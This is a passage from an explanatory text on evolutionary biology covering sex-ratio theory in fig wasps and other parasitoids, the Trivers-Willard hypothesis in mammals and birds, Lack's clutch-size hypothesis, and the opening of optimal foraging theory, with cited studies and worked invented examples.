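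In an invented example, a fig has room for 180 eggs, and every foundress lays 18 sons before she lays any daughters. A lone foundress fills the fig, and 10 per cent of her eggs are sons. If foundresses share the space equally, the proportion rises to 20 per cent with two and 30 per cent with three, close to the 21 and 30 per cent that the corrected formula predicts. A biologist could easily conclude that these females are skilled at judging their situation, but rivals affect each female only by leaving her less room for daughters. With four foundresses, the rule starts to overshoot, giving 40 per cent sons where the formula predicts 35.

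Wang, Sun and colleagues (2015), in *Non-quantitative adjustment of offspring sex ratios in pollinating fig wasps*, showed that foundresses of five species lay mostly sons first. They killed foundresses with ether at set times after entering the fig, and found that 66 to 70 per cent of the offspring from the first hour of laying were male, compared with 14 to 21 per cent of those from a whole lifetime. When the researchers put up to 70 foundresses into a single fig at once, the females got in each other's way and the proportion of sons reached 70 per cent, close to that of the first hour and well above the 50 per cent maximum in Hamilton's theory. Wang and colleagues concluded that these five species do not adjust their sex ratios to the number of foundresses, and that interference between females accounts for the whole increase in the proportion of sons.

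That conclusion is probably too strong. Crowding on this scale reveals the mechanism, but Greeff and Kjellberg argue that it can't show whether selection shaped the behaviour, because selection has had no chance to act on how females behave when so crowded. Laying order alone also cannot make a female produce more sons than she would by herself. Yet in 13 species, including three of the five that Wang and colleagues studied, mothers averaged more sons each when two shared a fig. Most of these comparisons lack statistical tests, but two experiments support them. Researchers placed a fertile foundress in a fig with other females that had been irradiated so that their eggs would not develop, or whose egg-laying organs had been cut off. The fertile foundress still produced more sons than lone foundresses did. Some species thus seem to combine the automatic effect of laying order with a direct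 response to the presence of other females.

Laying sons first is a rule of thumb in the sense introduced earlier. Selection may well have shaped it, since it occurs in three groups of fig wasps whose last common ancestor lived more than 70 million years ago. If selection did shape it, it acted on the order of laying and on the point at which a female switches from sons to daughters, and the measured sex ratio results from both.

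### What precision is worth

Greeff and Kjellberg calculated how much a foundress's fitness depends on the sex ratio of her brood. In a population where everyone lays equal numbers of sons and daughters, a lone foundress who lays 10 per cent sons has a fitness 80 per cent higher than one who lays 50 per cent. Her sons mate only with her daughters, so her success depends on how many daughters she has, and 90 out of 100 is 80 per cent more than 50. If she lays a fixed 21 per cent sons, the best proportion for two foundresses, her advantage is still 57 per cent. When two foundresses share the fig, laying 21 per cent sons gives an advantage of 23 per cent.

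Once every female lays 21 per cent sons, adjusting that share to the number of foundresses brings a useful gain, but a far smaller one than biasing the brood did in the first place. By the same reasoning, a lone foundress who cuts her share of sons to 10 per cent raises her fitness by about 15 per cent. Finer control adds almost nothing. When two females each lay 210 eggs and one lays the ideal 45 sons, the other can lay anywhere from 42 to 48 sons and keep 99.9 per cent of the best possible fitness.

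Even a loss this small could matter to selection in a large, stable population. But the best number of sons changes whenever a neighbour lays a few more eggs or a different share of sons. Large broods can also be rare, and Herre argued in 1987 that wasps deviate more from the optimum in situations they seldom meet. This may explain why the theory predicts the direction of the bias so reliably but its exact size less so. Selection for having mostly daughters is strong, while selection for an exact number of sons is weak and keeps shifting.

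### *Melittobia* and the missing adjustment

Some wasps seem not to adjust their sex ratio to the number of females laying on a host. *Melittobia* females lay on the young of solitary wasps and bees, and in several species only about 2 per cent of their offspring are sons. So low a proportion is expected when a female lays alone. But in laboratory experiments it hardly changed when many females shared a host, even though the formula predicts nearly 44 per cent sons when ten females do so.

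*Individual sex ratios and offspring emergence patterns in a parasitoid wasp* raised the possibility that fighting explains the shortage of sons, because *Melittobia* males kill each other. Another proposal was that females help one another, for example by tunnelling out of the host's nest together, so a mother might gain by producing more daughters who can help their relatives. Iritani, West and Abe (2021) modelled this idea in *Cooperative interactions among females can lead to even more extraordinary sex ratios*. Cooperation favoured fewer sons than local mate competition alone, but the predicted ratios were still far from the observed ones.

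The best-supported answer came from wild wasps. Abe, Iritani and colleagues (2021), in *A solution to a sex ratio puzzle in Melittobia wasps*, found that the proportion of sons a *Melittobia australica* female lays depends on whether she has left the place where she emerged. Females that stay lay their eggs alongside relatives, so the competing males are mostly kin however many foundresses there are, and selection keeps favouring very few sons. Females that have dispersed share hosts with unrelated females, and they lay a larger proportion of sons when more of them are present. Wasps in laboratory dishes never disperse, so they lay very few sons, as they would among relatives.

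The formula had assumed that foundresses were unrelated, and this explanation drops that assumption after a prediction failed. Several observations other than the sex ratios support the change. The researchers used DNA to study how closely the wild females were related. *Development of microsatellite markers and estimation of inbreeding frequency*, which also used genetic data, estimated that 87 per cent of matings in one Japanese population and nearly all of those in another were between siblings. In the first population, this implied an effective number of 1.15 foundresses per host, whereas direct counts gave a harmonic mean of 2.29. Related foundresses would explain the difference, but so would foundresses that contribute very unequal numbers of offspring.

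In a laboratory comparison, the proportion of sons was no different when sisters laid eggs together than when unrelated females did, according to the Japanese science agency JST. Meiji Gakuin University's *Researcher Jun Abe the Institute of Center for Liberal Arts has solved* (2021) explains that the females infer kinship from their own dispersal and do not recognise relatives directly. This cue is usually right in the wild, but in the laboratory it leads unrelated females to produce far fewer sons than would be best for them.

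Few species seem to recognise related co-foundresses directly. Gardner and Hardy (2020), in *Adjustment of sex allocation to co‐foundress number and kinship*, derived how many fewer sons a female should lay when she shares a patch with closer relatives. Their predictions agreed with experiments on another wasp, *Goniozus nephantidis*, in which relatedness had an effect size of 0.44 out of a maximum of 1. In an earlier analysis of seven studies of insects and mites, every effect was below 0.3.

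### *Sclerodermus* and the question of dominance

In *Sclerodermus*, several females paralyse a host together, lay their eggs on it and tend the brood for weeks. Iritani and colleagues put the proportion of sons at about 7 per cent, and Lehtonen and colleagues give a typical figure of around 10 per cent. The proportion seems to vary little with the number of foundresses or how closely they are related, so the explanation that worked for *Melittobia* does not easily apply here.

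Iritani and colleagues' model predicts that cooperation, too, has only a small effect on the sex ratio, even though a group can subdue a large host more successfully than a single wasp can. Genetic analysis of *Sclerodermus* broods had shown that many foundresses produce daughters, while the larger or earlier females produce most or all of the surviving sons. Lehtonen and colleagues therefore modelled conflict within groups of *n* foundresses in which only *d* dominant females have sons that survive.

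In one version, all foundresses lay the same proportion of sons before they know their rank, and the dominant females then kill the sons of the others. The proportion of sons among the adult offspring is then (*d* − 1)/(*d* + *n*). With ten foundresses (*n*), two of them dominant (*d*), this is 8 per cent, compared with 45 per cent under Hamilton's original formula. In another version, females know their rank before laying and the subordinates lay only daughters, so the proportion of sons in the same group is 20 per cent.

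The first figure is close to what biologists observe, but the match is weak evidence for the model. Lehtonen and colleagues built their models already knowing that a few females produced most of the sons, so reproducing that pattern does not test them. The predicted ratio also depends on the number of dominant females, which can be chosen to improve the fit. *Sclerodermus* females do sometimes eat eggs and young, but nobody has direct evidence that they target other females' sons.

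Sexing the eggs as well as the adults would distinguish the two versions. With ten foundresses, two of them dominant, about 31 per cent of the eggs should be male if the killing happens after laying, and most of those males should die before adulthood. If subordinates lay only daughters, 20 per cent of the eggs should be male, and no sons need to die.

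## Whether mothers in good condition have more sons

In larger animals, the best sex for an offspring may depend on the mother's health. Trivers and Willard (1973), in *Natural Selection of Parental Ability to Vary the Sex Ratio of Offspring*, argued that a mother in good condition should tend to have sons and a mother in poor condition should tend to have daughters. According to *Socioeconomic status and sex ratio in the contemporary Hungarian population*, this has become the most cited and most widely tested hypothesis in research on sex allocation. On average, the tests show a small effect in the predicted direction in hoofed mammals and no effect in primates. The effect in humans is disputed.

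### Three premises and a prediction

Trivers and Willard used caribou as their example. Their first premise is that a mother in better condition raises a heavier, stronger calf. The second is that the calf keeps some of this advantage as an adult, as rats from small litters do. The third is that good condition helps males more than females. A strong male can drive off rivals and mate with many females, while a strong female raises only somewhat more calves than a weak one.

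Suppose that half the mothers in a herd are in good condition and half in poor condition, and that each has one calf, equally likely to be male or female. The table gives invented figures for how many offspring each calf will have in its lifetime.

| Mother's condition | If the calf is a son | If the calf is a daughter |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 5 | 3.5 |
| Poor | 1 | 2.5 |

Sons and daughters both average 3 offspring, as Düsing's argument requires when the sexes are equally common. A mother who leaves the sex to chance therefore averages 3 grandchildren. A gene that makes mothers have sons when they are in good condition and daughters when they are in poor condition would spread, because its carriers would average 3.75 grandchildren, halfway between 5 for the sons and 2.5 for the daughters.

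The advantage of having sons when strong and daughters when weak shrinks as the trait spreads, because strong sons increasingly compete with each other. If strong mothers had only sons and weak mothers only daughters, each son would father 2.5 calves, and a strong mother would do better with a daughter. If a strong male always wins five times as many matings as a weak one, the outcome is stable when about 86 per cent of strong mothers' calves are sons and weak mothers have only daughters. The herd's calves would then be 43 per cent male. Trivers and Willard expected the two biases to cancel out across the population, in keeping with Fisher's equal investment, and in this example they nearly do.

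Within any one species, the argument predicts only the direction of the bias. Across species, it predicts that mothers should adjust the sex ratio most where males differ most in how many offspring they have. Trivers and Willard supported the argument with figures from existing work. In two species of seal, for example, females that gave birth early in the season had more than 120 sons per 100 daughters, and those that gave birth late had fewer than 80. Later studies are a fairer test, because these figures already existed when the argument was published.

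### The red deer of Rum

Dominant red deer females on the Scottish island of Rum had more sons, which seemed to fit the theory well. *Population density affects sex ratio variation in red deer* (Kruuk and colleagues, 1999) found that this pattern disappeared once the deer became crowded. The change took only about two generations. The proportion of males born each year also fell as density rose and after wet winters, both of which tend to leave pregnant females short of food.

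Females also had fewer calves in those years, so the researchers suspected that male fetuses were dying. If so, poorly fed mothers may have fewer sons simply because male fetuses are more fragile. A female who loses a son and has no calf that year gains little, apart from any strength she saves for her next calf. The researchers presumed that the earlier link with dominance had arisen through a different mechanism, before embryos implanted.

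They also compared Rum with studies of other hoofed mammals, and found that high-quality mothers had more sons only in populations below the number their habitat could support. The effect may depend on low density, since even a dominant female can be underfed on a crowded island. But density does not affect every population in the same way. *Sex-ratio variation in Soay sheep* (Coulson, Lindstrom and colleagues, 2002) found that sheep on the Scottish island of Hirta were more likely to have male lambs when the population was larger. Even for red deer, *Relationships between sex ratio, climate and density in red deer* (Mysterud, Yoccoz and colleagues, 2000) described the evidence on density as contrasting.

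### What the studies add up to

Brown and Silk (2002), in *Reconsidering the null hypothesis*, compared the sex ratios of offspring born to high-ranking and low-ranking primate mothers across studies and found an average difference of zero. The differences were larger in smaller samples, as would be expected from chance.

The theory has more support in hoofed mammals. *Maternal dominance, maternal condition, and offspring sex ratio in ungulate mammals* (Sheldon and West, 2004) combined 37 studies of 18 species and found a correlation of 0.09 between a mother's condition and having sons. The correlation was higher in studies that recorded the mother's dominance before conception, and close to zero in those that measured her body after conception. It was also higher in species whose males are much larger than females, which fits the prediction about differences between species.

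In *Facultative adjustment of the offspring sex ratio and male attractiveness*, Booksmythe, Mautz and colleagues (2017) tested an extension of the theory, which predicts that females with attractive mates should have more sons if sons inherit their father's attractiveness. The average correlation was between 0.064 and 0.095, but it did not hold after correcting for publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published more often than negative ones.

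The table converts these correlations into sex ratios, assuming that half the mothers fall into each group and that half of all offspring are male.

| Studies | Correlation | Sons in the favoured group | Sons in the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoofed mammals, all studies (Sheldon and West) | 0.09 | 54.5% | 45.5% |
| Dominance, before conception | 0.17 to 0.25 | 58.5% to 62.5% | 37.5% to 41.5% |
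| Body measures, after conception | 0.05 to 0.06 | 52.5% to 53% | 47% to 47.5% |
| Attractive mates (Booksmythe and colleagues) | 0.064 to 0.095 | 53% to 55% | 45% to 47% |

Effects this small make publication bias a serious problem. A researcher needs nearly 1,000 births for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a nine-point difference at the usual significance threshold. With 50 births, only a gap of about 28 points would be significant, so a study that small must exaggerate the effect at least threefold to detect it. If journals prefer significant results, the published studies will overstate the effect or show one that doesn't exist.

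The timing of the measurements might explain some of the failures. *Maternal Condition Does Not Influence Birth Sex Ratios in Anubis Baboons* describes a 2004 analysis by Elissa Cameron of more than 400 studies of mammals, about a third of which significantly supported the theory. Of the 25 that measured the mother's condition around conception, 22 significantly supported it. Measuring condition then makes biological sense, because a mother's later weight partly reflects the pregnancy itself. But Cameron, like Sheldon and West, was sorting existing results, and 25 studies is a small part of 400. Testing the pattern requires new studies that specify the measurement in advance. The baboon study itself found no effect of the mother's condition.

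### Human births

Researchers have tested the theory on humans using measures of parental condition that range from wealth to facial dominance. Ecole Normale Supérieure's *Are parents naturally biased towards their sons or daughters* describes a 2023 synthesis in which Valentin Thouzeau and colleagues combined 821 tests from 87 studies. They concluded that parents in good condition have more sons, though Thouzeau called the effect "very small", and that publication bias alone could not explain the results. In January 2024, *Evidence from millions of births refutes the Trivers-Willard hypothesis in humans* drew the opposite conclusion in the same journal as the synthesis.

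Large samples deserve more weight, because detecting a difference of half a percentage point would take more than 300,000 births, far more than most studies of parents' traits include. The statistician Andrew Gelman has long criticised such small studies, including one of American billionaires in which he found "fatal statistical errors" (*How not to analyze noisy data* (2016)). In *A science journalist sent me an email* (2025), he acknowledged that they would work if human sex ratios varied as much as those of the Seychelles warbler, a small island bird.

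The 821 tests also average more than nine per study, which gives researchers many chances to find an effect. Results in *Mortality perceptions in the context of the Trivers-Willard hypothesis* (2026) depended heavily on the choice of measure. Some tests found no clear effect or the reverse of the predicted one, while exploratory tests based on the parents' own early lives supported the theory. Exploratory results like these are a reason to run another study, but until then they are only weak evidence.

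### Chromosomes as a constraint

In mammals, unlike in wasps, the father's sperm determines the sex. Trivers and Willard accepted that a mammal mother could therefore bias the ratio only if sperm or young of one sex died more often. The later the death, the less she gains. In the caribou example, a weak mother's son gives her 1 grandchild. If she loses him early enough to conceive again that season, the replacement gives her 1.75 on average, since it is equally likely to be a son or a daughter. If she has to wait a year to conceive again, she has lost a calf and gained very little.

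Birds provide a rough check on how much this constraint matters. A chick's sex depends on which chromosome the mother's egg carries, so she might be able to influence it before laying. If the father's role were the main obstacle in mammals, birds should show much larger biases. But the correlations Booksmythe and colleagues found in birds were no larger than the average in hoofed mammals. The comparison is loose, because the bird studies concern fathers' attractiveness and the mammal studies concern mothers' condition, but it suggests that chromosomes are only part of the explanation.

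A lack of heritable variation may also be part of the explanation. Song and Zhang (2024) discuss work by Zietsch and colleagues, who used the sexes of cousins to estimate the heritability of the human sex ratio. The estimate was indistinguishable from zero, with an upper limit of about 0.2 per cent. All women could still already share a weak tendency to have more sons when in good condition.

### When the theory predicts more daughters

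The three premises leave out how long sons and daughters live. Suppose good condition gives a male one extra calf in each breeding season and a female half a calf. If males breed for one season and females for three, good condition adds 1 calf over a son's lifetime but 1.5 over a daughter's. A mother in good condition should then have daughters, even though condition helps males more in any one season.

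Schindler and colleagues built a model in 2015 that takes such differences into account. From field data on survival, growth and reproduction, they calculated the reproductive value of sons and daughters, meaning how much each could be expected to contribute to later generations. For bighorn sheep, the model predicted that large mothers should have sons, as Trivers and Willard had argued. For Columbian ground squirrels it predicted the reverse, even though large male squirrels had more offspring than large females, and small males had fewer than small females. Lowering one parameter for male survival by 1 per cent replaced the squirrels' reversed pattern with a curved one.

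Peter Neuhaus, who contributed the squirrel data, advised biologists in *Correlations and imbalances between mother's state and offspring sex ratios* (2015) to "take into account as many factors as possible". The advice is sound, but it makes the theory harder to refute. If strong mothers can favour sons in one species and daughters in another, a biologist can find an explanation for almost any result. Rival theories provide still more explanations. *Testing secondary sex ratio bias hypotheses in white‐tailed deer in Mississippi, USA* (Dentinger, Dolan Todt and colleagues, 2024) lists local resource competition as another hypothesis about maternal condition. It predicts that where daughters stay near their mother and compete with her for food, a mother in poor condition should have sons, who will leave.

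A result can count as a failed prediction only if the biologist derives the direction of the sex bias from life-history data before looking at the births. Bighorn sheep come close to providing such a test. Blanchard and colleagues reported in 2005 that the sheep did not show the predicted bias, although the theory's premises seemed to hold. Schindler's model also favours sons for large mothers, so a different life history cannot explain the result. Either the mothers cannot adjust the sex of their lambs, or the advantage of doing so is too small for selection to have produced the ability.

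### Recent tests

Biologists can also test the premises directly by checking whether the favoured sex does better. Santoro, Losada and colleagues did this with pied flycatchers in Spain in *Songbird brood sex ratio varies in response to male attractiveness* (2026). In 643 broods, the sexes were about equal when the father had a large white forehead patch, which females find attractive, and when the year was good for raising young. Broods had more daughters when fathers were less attractive and in bad years. The effect was again small, roughly two percentage points for a typical difference in patch size.

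The researchers then tracked the nestlings' own breeding for the rest of their lives. Neither the father's attractiveness nor the rearing conditions affected the lifetime success of sons or daughters. The birds had shifted their sex ratio as predicted, but there was no sign of the benefit that was supposed to explain the shift. But only 209 of the 2,796 nestlings later produced young in the study area, so the study could easily have missed a small benefit.

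Other recent results are mixed. According to the American Society of Naturalists, Atkins Coleman and colleagues found that Carolina wren mothers were more likely to have sons when their mates brought more food, and that these sons grew larger. But *Limited evidence of biased offspring sex allocation* reports that a field experiment with more than 2,000 wood ducklings found no excess of sons from mothers in better condition. In the numbat, a small Australian marsupial, 29 years of captive breeding records showed no effect of parents' weight on the sex of their young (*Parental effects on offspring sex ratio in the Numbat (Myrmecobius fasciatus)*).

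### Feeding the kakapo

Conservationists in New Zealand have nevertheless used the theory to manage an endangered species. The kakapo is a flightless, nocturnal parrot. Males gather to display for females, and a few males get most of the matings. *Effects of supplementary feeding on the offspring sex ratio of kakapo* (Clout, Elliott and Robertson, 2002) put the world population at about 62, with more adult males than females. Managers had been giving the birds extra food to help them breed. More chicks survived, but only 30 per cent of the offspring were female, according to *Dieting to Save a Species* (Milius).

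The theory suggested that the extra food was causing the shortage of daughters, so in 2001 managers restricted the diet of the heaviest females and kept feeding the thin ones generously. The next season, the females on restricted diets laid 9 male and 10 female eggs, and the thin ones laid 7 male and 9 female eggs.

If 70 per cent of eggs had still been male, the dieting females would have had only about a 3 per cent chance of laying so few sons. That is encouraging, but the managers did not keep any heavy females on full rations for comparison. They had also intervened because the sex ratio was unusually skewed, and in a small population an unusual ratio tends to be followed by a more ordinary one even without intervention. *Ex-situ avian sex skews* reports a similar change in captive parrots, whose offspring were mostly male in earlier records but have had a median sex ratio of 50:50 since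 2000.

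## How many eggs a bird should lay

In 1947 the British ornithologist David Lack proposed that birds lay the number of eggs per nesting attempt, or clutch size, that yields the most surviving young. Many birds turned out to lay fewer eggs than this, and biologists have since tested several disadvantages of larger clutches that might explain the difference.

### Lack's hypothesis

When Lack began this work, many biologists thought that birds kept their clutches small so that the population would not exhaust its food. Godfray, Partridge and Harvey (1991) write in *Clutch Size* that Lack saw that selection on individuals would normally outweigh selection on populations. In species whose chicks hatch helpless, he expected the number of chicks the parents could feed to limit clutch size.

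The table gives invented figures, loosely based on an example for tits in Nur, in *The Cost of Reproduction in Birds*.

| Eggs in the clutch | Chance that each egg yields a breeding adult | Expected number of breeding adults |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18.0% | 0.90 |
| 7 | 16.8% | 1.18 |
| 9 | 15.1% | 1.36 |
| 11 | 12.7% | 1.40 |
| 13 | 10.0% | 1.30 |

Every extra egg lowers each chick's chance of surviving, because the parents have to share the food among more chicks. Up to a clutch of eleven, an extra egg still raises the total number of chicks that survive. Lack's hypothesis therefore predicts a clutch of eleven, even though each chick would be more likely to survive in a clutch of five.

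The prediction holds only if the clutch size that does best this year also does best over the parent's lifetime. A bird that exhausts itself feeding eleven chicks may raise fewer in later years. Godfray and colleagues describe some parasitic wasps that probably do meet this condition. The mother injects a single egg into another insect, and the egg divides into up to several thousand identical larvae. A larger brood takes no extra effort from her, and these wasps do have the largest broods of any parasitic wasps.

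### Adding chicks to the nest

Lack based his hypothesis partly on the great tits of Wytham Woods, near Oxford. In 1987 Mark Boyce and Christopher Perrins reported that the average clutch there was well below the most productive size. A textbook from McGraw Hill presents this study as a clear test because the researchers left the nests undisturbed. But such counts don't show whether a typical pair would raise more young by laying more eggs. Pairs with good territories may lay more eggs and also raise more young, in which case the other pairs would gain nothing by laying as many.

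Biologists avoid this problem by moving newly hatched chicks between nests, so that some parents raise more young than they laid eggs for and others raise fewer. Vander Werf (1992), in *Lack's Clutch Size Hypothesis*, combined 42 experiments that enlarged broods. On average, the enlarged broods produced 0.55 standard deviations more fledglings (young that leave the nest). Vander Werf concluded that the evidence did not support Lack's hypothesis.

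However, not every fledgling survives to breed. Lars Gustafsson and William Sutherland enlarged the broods of collared flycatchers on the Swedish island of Gotland, where most surviving young return to breed near their birthplace. They reported in 1988 that the enlarged broods produced more fledglings, but that these survived less well. The nests with their original number of chicks contributed the most young to the breeding population, as Lack had predicted.

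Alatalo and Lundberg (1989), in *Clutch size of the Pied Flycatcher Ficedula hypoleuca*, found a similar pattern in a related species. They studied 204 nests, adding or removing one or two chicks at most of them and leaving the rest unchanged. Larger broods produced more fledglings, but lighter ones. Fewer than 1 per cent of the young returned to the study area, so they estimated survival from the fledglings' weights, using figures from collared flycatchers. By this estimate, adding chicks brought no gain in surviving young. Vander Werf's result therefore shows that parents can raise extra chicks to fledging, but not whether they end up with more descendants.

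### The cost to the parents' survival

In 1966 George Williams argued that animals have to balance current against future reproduction. Eric Charnov and John Krebs applied this to clutch size in 1974. Their model sums a parent's chance of surviving and half the number of its young that survive to breed. The young count for half because each carries half of the parent's genes.

Suppose that 44 per cent of parents survive to the next year after raising nine chicks, and 40 per cent after raising eleven. Adding these to the figures in the table gives 0.68 + 0.44 = 1.12 for nine chicks and 0.70 + 0.40 = 1.10 for eleven, so the best clutch falls from eleven to nine. This small difference in survival is enough to change the best clutch because the two clutches were almost equally productive to begin with.

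A difference that small is hard to detect. Nur points out that a comparison of 40 and 44 per cent survival would not reach statistical significance even with 1,000 birds in each group. A researcher would need nearly 2,400 in each for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. A typical experiment that finds no drop in survival therefore provides little evidence about whether there is one.

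Nur's own experiment used much larger changes in brood size. He gave blue tits in Wytham 3, 6, 9, 12 or 15 chicks, and females with 3 were more than twice as likely to be recaptured in a later year as females with 15. Recapture rates fell with brood size in two of the three years, and only in females. Results for great tits in the same wood were less consistent. When Boyce and Perrins added four chicks, 40 per cent of females survived, compared with 63 per cent when they removed four. But survival was 45 per cent with three chicks added and 42 per cent with three removed.

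Experiments on pied flycatchers also disagree. Alatalo and Lundberg found no effect of brood size on how many parents returned the next year, though they had only 29 to 44 males in each group. In *Low male return rate due to clutch enlargements in the pied flycatcher* (1997), Siikamäki, Hovi and Rätti changed clutches by one or two eggs and found that fewer males returned after raising the enlarged ones. Return rates are an imperfect measure of survival, because a missing bird may have moved elsewhere.

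### The cost to later breeding

Parents may survive a large brood but breed less successfully afterwards. Gustafsson and Sutherland found no loss of survival among collared flycatchers that had raised extra chicks, but these birds were less fecund in later years. Nur describes a Norwegian experiment in which pairs of rooks that had raised enlarged broods fledged fewer young the next year than control pairs did, mainly because fewer of their eggs hatched.

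Nur's blue tits laid normal clutches the year after raising a large brood, but fewer of their new young survived the first three months after fledging. A researcher who counted only eggs or nestlings would have found no effect. These experiments support the idea that raising a larger brood reduces a parent's later reproductive success, but they don't show that the reduction is the right size to explain the clutches that birds lay.

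### Different parents, different best clutches

The best clutch size may also differ from one pair to another. Suppose a pair with plenty of caterpillars nearby does best with eleven eggs and a pair with few does best with seven. If each lays its own best number, a biologist will find that the average clutch is nine, although clutches of eleven leave the most young, and neither pair would gain by laying a different number.

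Pettifor, Perrins and McCleery proposed this explanation for the Wytham great tits in 1988. It predicts that parents should do worse if they have to raise either more or fewer chicks than they laid eggs for, whether they laid seven or eleven. Without this prediction, which experiments could prove false, the explanation could fit any clutch, since whatever a bird lays might be called best for that bird.

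Pettifor (2001), in *The individual optimization of fitness*, tested this with ten years of data from 1,392 great tit nests, including 575 with experimentally altered broods. Nests with at least two extra young fledged about 11 on average, compared with 8.7 in nests close to their original size. But the number of young that later bred in the population was highest when parents raised 0.42 more young than the number of eggs they had laid, and this difference was not significantly different from zero. When pairs raised the same number of chicks, those that had originally laid more eggs also had more young survive to breed, as we would expect if more capable parents lay larger clutches.

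The Wytham result was once disputed. Godfray and colleagues report that Nur and Pettifor's group had earlier analysed the same great tit data with different statistics and reached opposite conclusions. The evidence from elsewhere is less clear. Tinbergen and Both (1999), in *Is clutch size individually optimized?*, gave the same number of chicks to great tits that had laid different numbers of eggs. They expected the pairs that had laid more eggs to do better, but three years of results supported this only weakly. Individual differences therefore explain the Wytham clutches well, but they do not yet provide a general rule.

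### Good years and bad years

Boyce and Perrins explained the small clutches at Wytham differently. Large clutches might do very well in good years but badly in poor ones. Growth in the number of descendants compounds across generations, so one disastrous year can cancel the gains from several good ones.

Suppose birds that lay small clutches leave 1.2 descendants each in a good year and 0.8 in a bad one, while birds that lay large clutches leave 1.7 and 0.4. Selection favours the small clutch, even though the large one has the higher average, 1.05 against 1.00. After one generation in each kind of year, 100 birds that lay small clutches have 96 descendants, while 100 that lay large ones have 68.

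The example assumes that each generation lives for one year. Great tits can breed in several years, and Godfray and colleagues thought Boyce and Perrins's way of applying the calculation to such birds needed more study. Pettifor's later results raise a more basic difficulty, because enlarged broods did not contribute significantly more breeding adults than control broods in any of the ten years. Larger clutches may therefore have had no advantage for bad years to cancel.

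Weather does matter in some populations. Alatalo and Lundberg's flycatchers laid an average of 6.8 eggs in both 1983 and 1984, but during the main nestling period it rained on one day in nine in 1983 and eight days in nine in 1984. Extra chicks seemed to be an advantage in 1983 but brought no gain in 1984. The females presumably could not predict the weather when they laid.

A much longer study found that harsh conditions had a weaker influence on the trade-off. In *Ecological harshness has a weak influence on reproductive trade-offs*, Bliard, Martin and colleagues (2026) analysed 7,287 great tit broods from 58 years at Wytham. The relationship between the number of chicks and their weight hardly changed with conditions. In harsh years, but not in others, mothers with heavier chicks had more of them survive to breed, though this result was uncertain. The researchers did not alter the broods,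 so differences between parents may have hidden part of the trade-off.

### The survival cost in later reviews

Single experiments are usually too small to show whether caring for young reduces parents' survival, so biologists have pooled their results. Santos and Nakagawa (2012), in *The costs of parental care*, found that extra work reduced survival in males but not in females, and that less work did not improve survival in either sex. Bleu, Gamelon and Sæther reviewed 53 studies of male vertebrates, mostly birds, and found a trade-off between current reproduction and later survival or breeding in 29 per cent of the species.

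Winder, Simons and Burke (2025), in *No evidence for a trade-off between reproduction and survival in a meta-analysis*, combined 58 estimates from experiments with 20 from undisturbed nests, and found no difference between the sexes in how brood size affected survival. In the experiments, each extra chick reduced a parent's odds of surviving by about 5 per cent, but the confidence interval ran from a 13 per cent reduction to a 4 per cent increase. When they measured the change in brood size relative to each species' normal clutch, the reduction in survival was statistically significant, and doubling the brood reduced the odds by about 24 per cent. In undisturbed nests, birds that laid more eggs survived better, which suggests that differences in quality between parents can hide the harm of raising more chicks.

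Winder and colleagues also projected their estimate over a lifetime. For typical combinations of clutch size and survival, birds that raised more chicks would gain slightly, so the researchers concluded that survival costs do not explain clutch size within a species. That conclusion is stronger than the data allow. The drop from 44 to 40 per cent in the earlier example reduces the odds by about 8 per cent for each extra chick. This is well inside their confidence interval, yet it changed the best clutch. Their projection also counts young without allowing for the poorer survival of underfed chicks. With the average estimate of 5 per cent, the clutches of nine and eleven would score 1.12 and 1.11. The survival cost would then be a small part of the explanation, and selection between the two clutches would be very weak.

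Comparing species provides another test. If parents hold back to protect their future breeding, long-lived species should be less willing to work harder for extra chicks. *Trade‐offs in avian parental care* (McKinnon, Lagisz and colleagues, 2026) examined 313 estimates from 31 species. Parents did provide more care to enlarged broods and less to reduced ones, but adult survival, clutch size and the number of broods per year explained little or none of the variation between species in these responses. McKinnon and colleagues caution that changing brood size may also alter how parents perceive other things, such as the risk from predators, so the experiments may not isolate the trade-off.

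### When an added trade-off is a discovery

A biologist who predicts that a bird will lay eleven eggs and finds nine can always assume a survival cost just large enough to make nine the best number. A short winter day could explain the hypothetical bird's two grams of fat in the same way. If biologists added such costs without separate evidence, critics would be right to say that adaptationists always find another story.

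An added trade-off is a discovery only if biologists can measure it separately from the clutch size it is meant to explain and find that it is large enough to account for the difference. Otherwise it only protects the theory. The same standard applies to constraints. Long-tailed skuas never lay more than two eggs, which Godfray and colleagues attribute to the birds' habit of incubating eggs on their feet instead of building a nest. Biologists can observe this habit without counting eggs. There is also evidence that skuas avoid building nests because of predators, which took far more eggs when researchers supplied nests.

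The poorer survival of chicks from enlarged broods meets the standard in Gotland's flycatchers, because researchers followed the young until they bred. Individual differences meet it in Wytham, but not in Tinbergen and Both's study. The reduction in survival is measurable and probably real, but nobody has shown that it is usually large enough to explain the missing eggs, so a biologist who relies on it for a particular species needs to measure it in that species.

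Several costs may also explain a brood size together when none is large enough to do so alone. Combining costs gives a biologist more ways to explain away a failed prediction, so the biologist needs to measure each cost separately, preferably in the same birds. Winder and colleagues cite a few studies with such measurements, including work on kestrels and great tits. In those studies, the most common brood size was the best one only when the researchers combined the costs.

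## What foraging animals eat and when they move on

How many chicks a pair of birds can raise depends partly on how fast the parents find food. Since the 1960s, biologists have tried to predict how animals feed by assuming that selection favours those that gain the most energy per unit of time, an approach called optimal foraging theory. Most tests concern two models, one for which prey an animal will eat and one for when it will leave a place where food is running out. Animals usually respond in the direction the models predict but seldom match the exact values.

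### When to ignore poorer prey

Suppose a thrush hunts two kinds of worm. A large worm contains 10 units of energy and takes 5 seconds to handle, so it yields 2 units per second of handling. A small worm contains 2 units and takes 2 seconds, so it yields 1 unit per second. The thrush can't search while it is handling a worm.

When the thrush comes across a small worm, it has already done the searching, so eating the worm takes only 2 seconds of handling. The bird could spend those seconds hunting large worms instead. If it finds a large worm for every 3 seconds of searching and handles it in 5, it gets 10 units every 8 seconds, or 1.25 per second. Two seconds of hunting are then worth 2.5 units, more than the 2 units in the small worm, so the thrush should leave it. If large worms take 15 seconds to find, hunting them yields only 0.5 units per second, and the thrush should eat small ones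 too. It should start eating small worms when large ones take more than 5 seconds to find.

In symbols, let *e* be the energy in a prey item, *h* its handling time and *λ* the number the animal meets per second of searching. With 1 for the better type and 2 for the poorer, the animal should take the poorer type only if

*e*₂/*h*₂ > *λ*₁*e*₁/(1 + *λ*₁*h*₁).

The right-hand side is the rate of gain from eating the better type alone. The abundance of the poorer type, *λ*₂, appears on neither side. The table shows why by giving the thrush's energy gain per second.

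| Small worms eaten per large worm | Large worms take 3 seconds to find | Large worms take 15 seconds to find |
|---|---|---|
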